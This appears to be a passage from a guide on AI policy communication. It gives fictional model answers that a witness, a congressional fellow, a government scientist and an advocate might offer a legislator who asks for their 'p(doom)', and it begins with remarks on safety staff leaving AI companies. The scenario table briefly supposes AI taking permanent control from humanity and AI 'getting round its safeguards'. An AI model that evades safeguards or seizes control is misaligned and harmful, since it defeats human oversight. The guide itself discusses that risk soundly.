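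The advocate who wanted more criticism also urged the companies' governance staff to consider moving to government work. Another person objected that the companies would be left with almost nobody who took safety seriously. A third said that governments hire slowly, so there was no shame in staying until an offer came with a start date. The objection is strongest if everyone leaves at once. A few departures may help both the companies and governments, if the people who stay still argue with their managers.

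Not every departure is a protest. Reich's might look political because he left the institute on 17 January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration, but he said he had seriously considered staying. The institute's future was uncertain, but he was also using up a sabbatical from Stanford and had other projects he wanted to finish.

### Answering "What is your p(doom)?"

Suppose a legislator puts this question to an independent witness, a congressional fellow, a government scientist and an advocate. All four think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity by 2100. The drafts below are illustrations, and the people quoted in them are fictional.

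The independent witness has the most freedom because she speaks only for herself. Her full answer is in the middle column, read from top to bottom, and takes about a minute to say.

| Part of the answer | The witness's words | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "By doom I mean that AI kills everyone, or takes control from us for good." | A member thinks she means mass unemployment |
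| Estimate and time limit | "I'd put the chance of that by 2100 at about 10%, if governments do roughly what they're doing now." | A headline says it will happen this decade, or a member assumes that new laws are already included |
| Range | "With more evidence I could end up anywhere between 3% and 25%." | The 10% sounds like a measurement |
| Basis | "This is my judgement, because we have no past cases to count." | A member thinks she calculated it from accident data |
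| Spread of views | "AI researchers surveyed in 2024 typically said 10% too, with no deadline. Skilled forecasters asked in 2022 about extinction alone said less than half of 1%." | Her view passes for a consensus |
| What would change it | "I'd go lower if companies could show how they'd control systems smarter than us, and higher if AI kept getting round its safeguards." | The number seems like an article of faith |
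| Policy | "Even if my number is ten times too high, I'd want outsiders to test the most powerful models before release." | The member has a frightening number and nothing to do about it |

If the chair gives her only ten seconds, she should keep the outcome, the date and the estimate, and say that the estimate is a judgement. She can offer to send the rest in writing. Keeping only the number would be the worst choice, because everyone listening would attach their own definition and deadline to it.

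For the congressional fellow, it matters who is asking. If it is her own boss, in private, frank advice is her job:

"My own estimate is a roughly 10% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control of AI by 2100, though plenty of good forecasters would say under 1%. You don't have to choose between these estimates on this bill, because I think the tests are worth the cost even at 1%. If a reporter asks you, I'd rather you didn't use my number. I'd talk about what the tests could catch."

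She leaves out much of the detail because her boss can ask for it. The last two sentences are useful to a politician, who might otherwise have to defend an estimate that she did not make. If a member from another office asks the same question in a corridor, the fellow has to avoid committing her boss:

"My boss hasn't put a number on it, so I'd better not give one while I'm working for her. Personally, I do take the risk seriously. I can send you the main surveys, which disagree a lot."

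The government scientist is testifying on behalf of her institute, which has made no estimate and has not cleared her to give her own:

"The institute hasn't estimated that. Our tests show what particular models can do, but we can't use them to estimate the chance of extinction. My personal estimate is high enough to worry me, but I'm not cleared to give it here. I'll ask whether I can send it to you. Published estimates range from well under 1% to 25% or more."

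Some institutes might not even let her mention her worry. She could then say that she can't give personal views as the institute's witness, and that the legislator should not read anything into her silence. This is much less informative, but the legislator would at least know there may be more to hear and could ask someone who is free to answer.

The advocate can give her number, but she also wants a vote, and the legislator should know that:

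"I think there's about a 10% chance that by 2100 AI will kill everyone or take control from us for good. That's why I do this job, so I'm not neutral. My estimate is a judgement, and some very good forecasters would say less than 1%. Other groups in our coalition have different worries, such as the safety of children, but we all want you to vote for testing before release."

A researcher whose coalition has agreed not to campaign on a number can say so before giving her own. She would be wrong to cite only the survey that matches her estimate, or to move its deadline up from 2100 because that sounds too far away to matter.

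A speaker can honestly decline to give a number if she says she is declining and explains why, but not if her refusal suggests that she isn't worried. Any of the four would mislead the legislator by saying "I don't have a number". "Nobody knows" is true but would have nearly the same effect. The scientist could also mislead by replying only that her tests had found no model capable of causing extinction. That would be accurate about today's models, but the legislator asked what she expects. Someone who has no stable estimate can say so, as Jason Matheny may have done in 2023.

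Refusing to forecast is also misleading if the speaker does it selectively. A witness who predicts that AI will cure most cancers within 15 years can't then, when asked about catastrophe, claim that she never makes forecasts. Legislators would hear a confident forecast of the benefits and none of the danger, and would probably conclude that she thought the danger was small.
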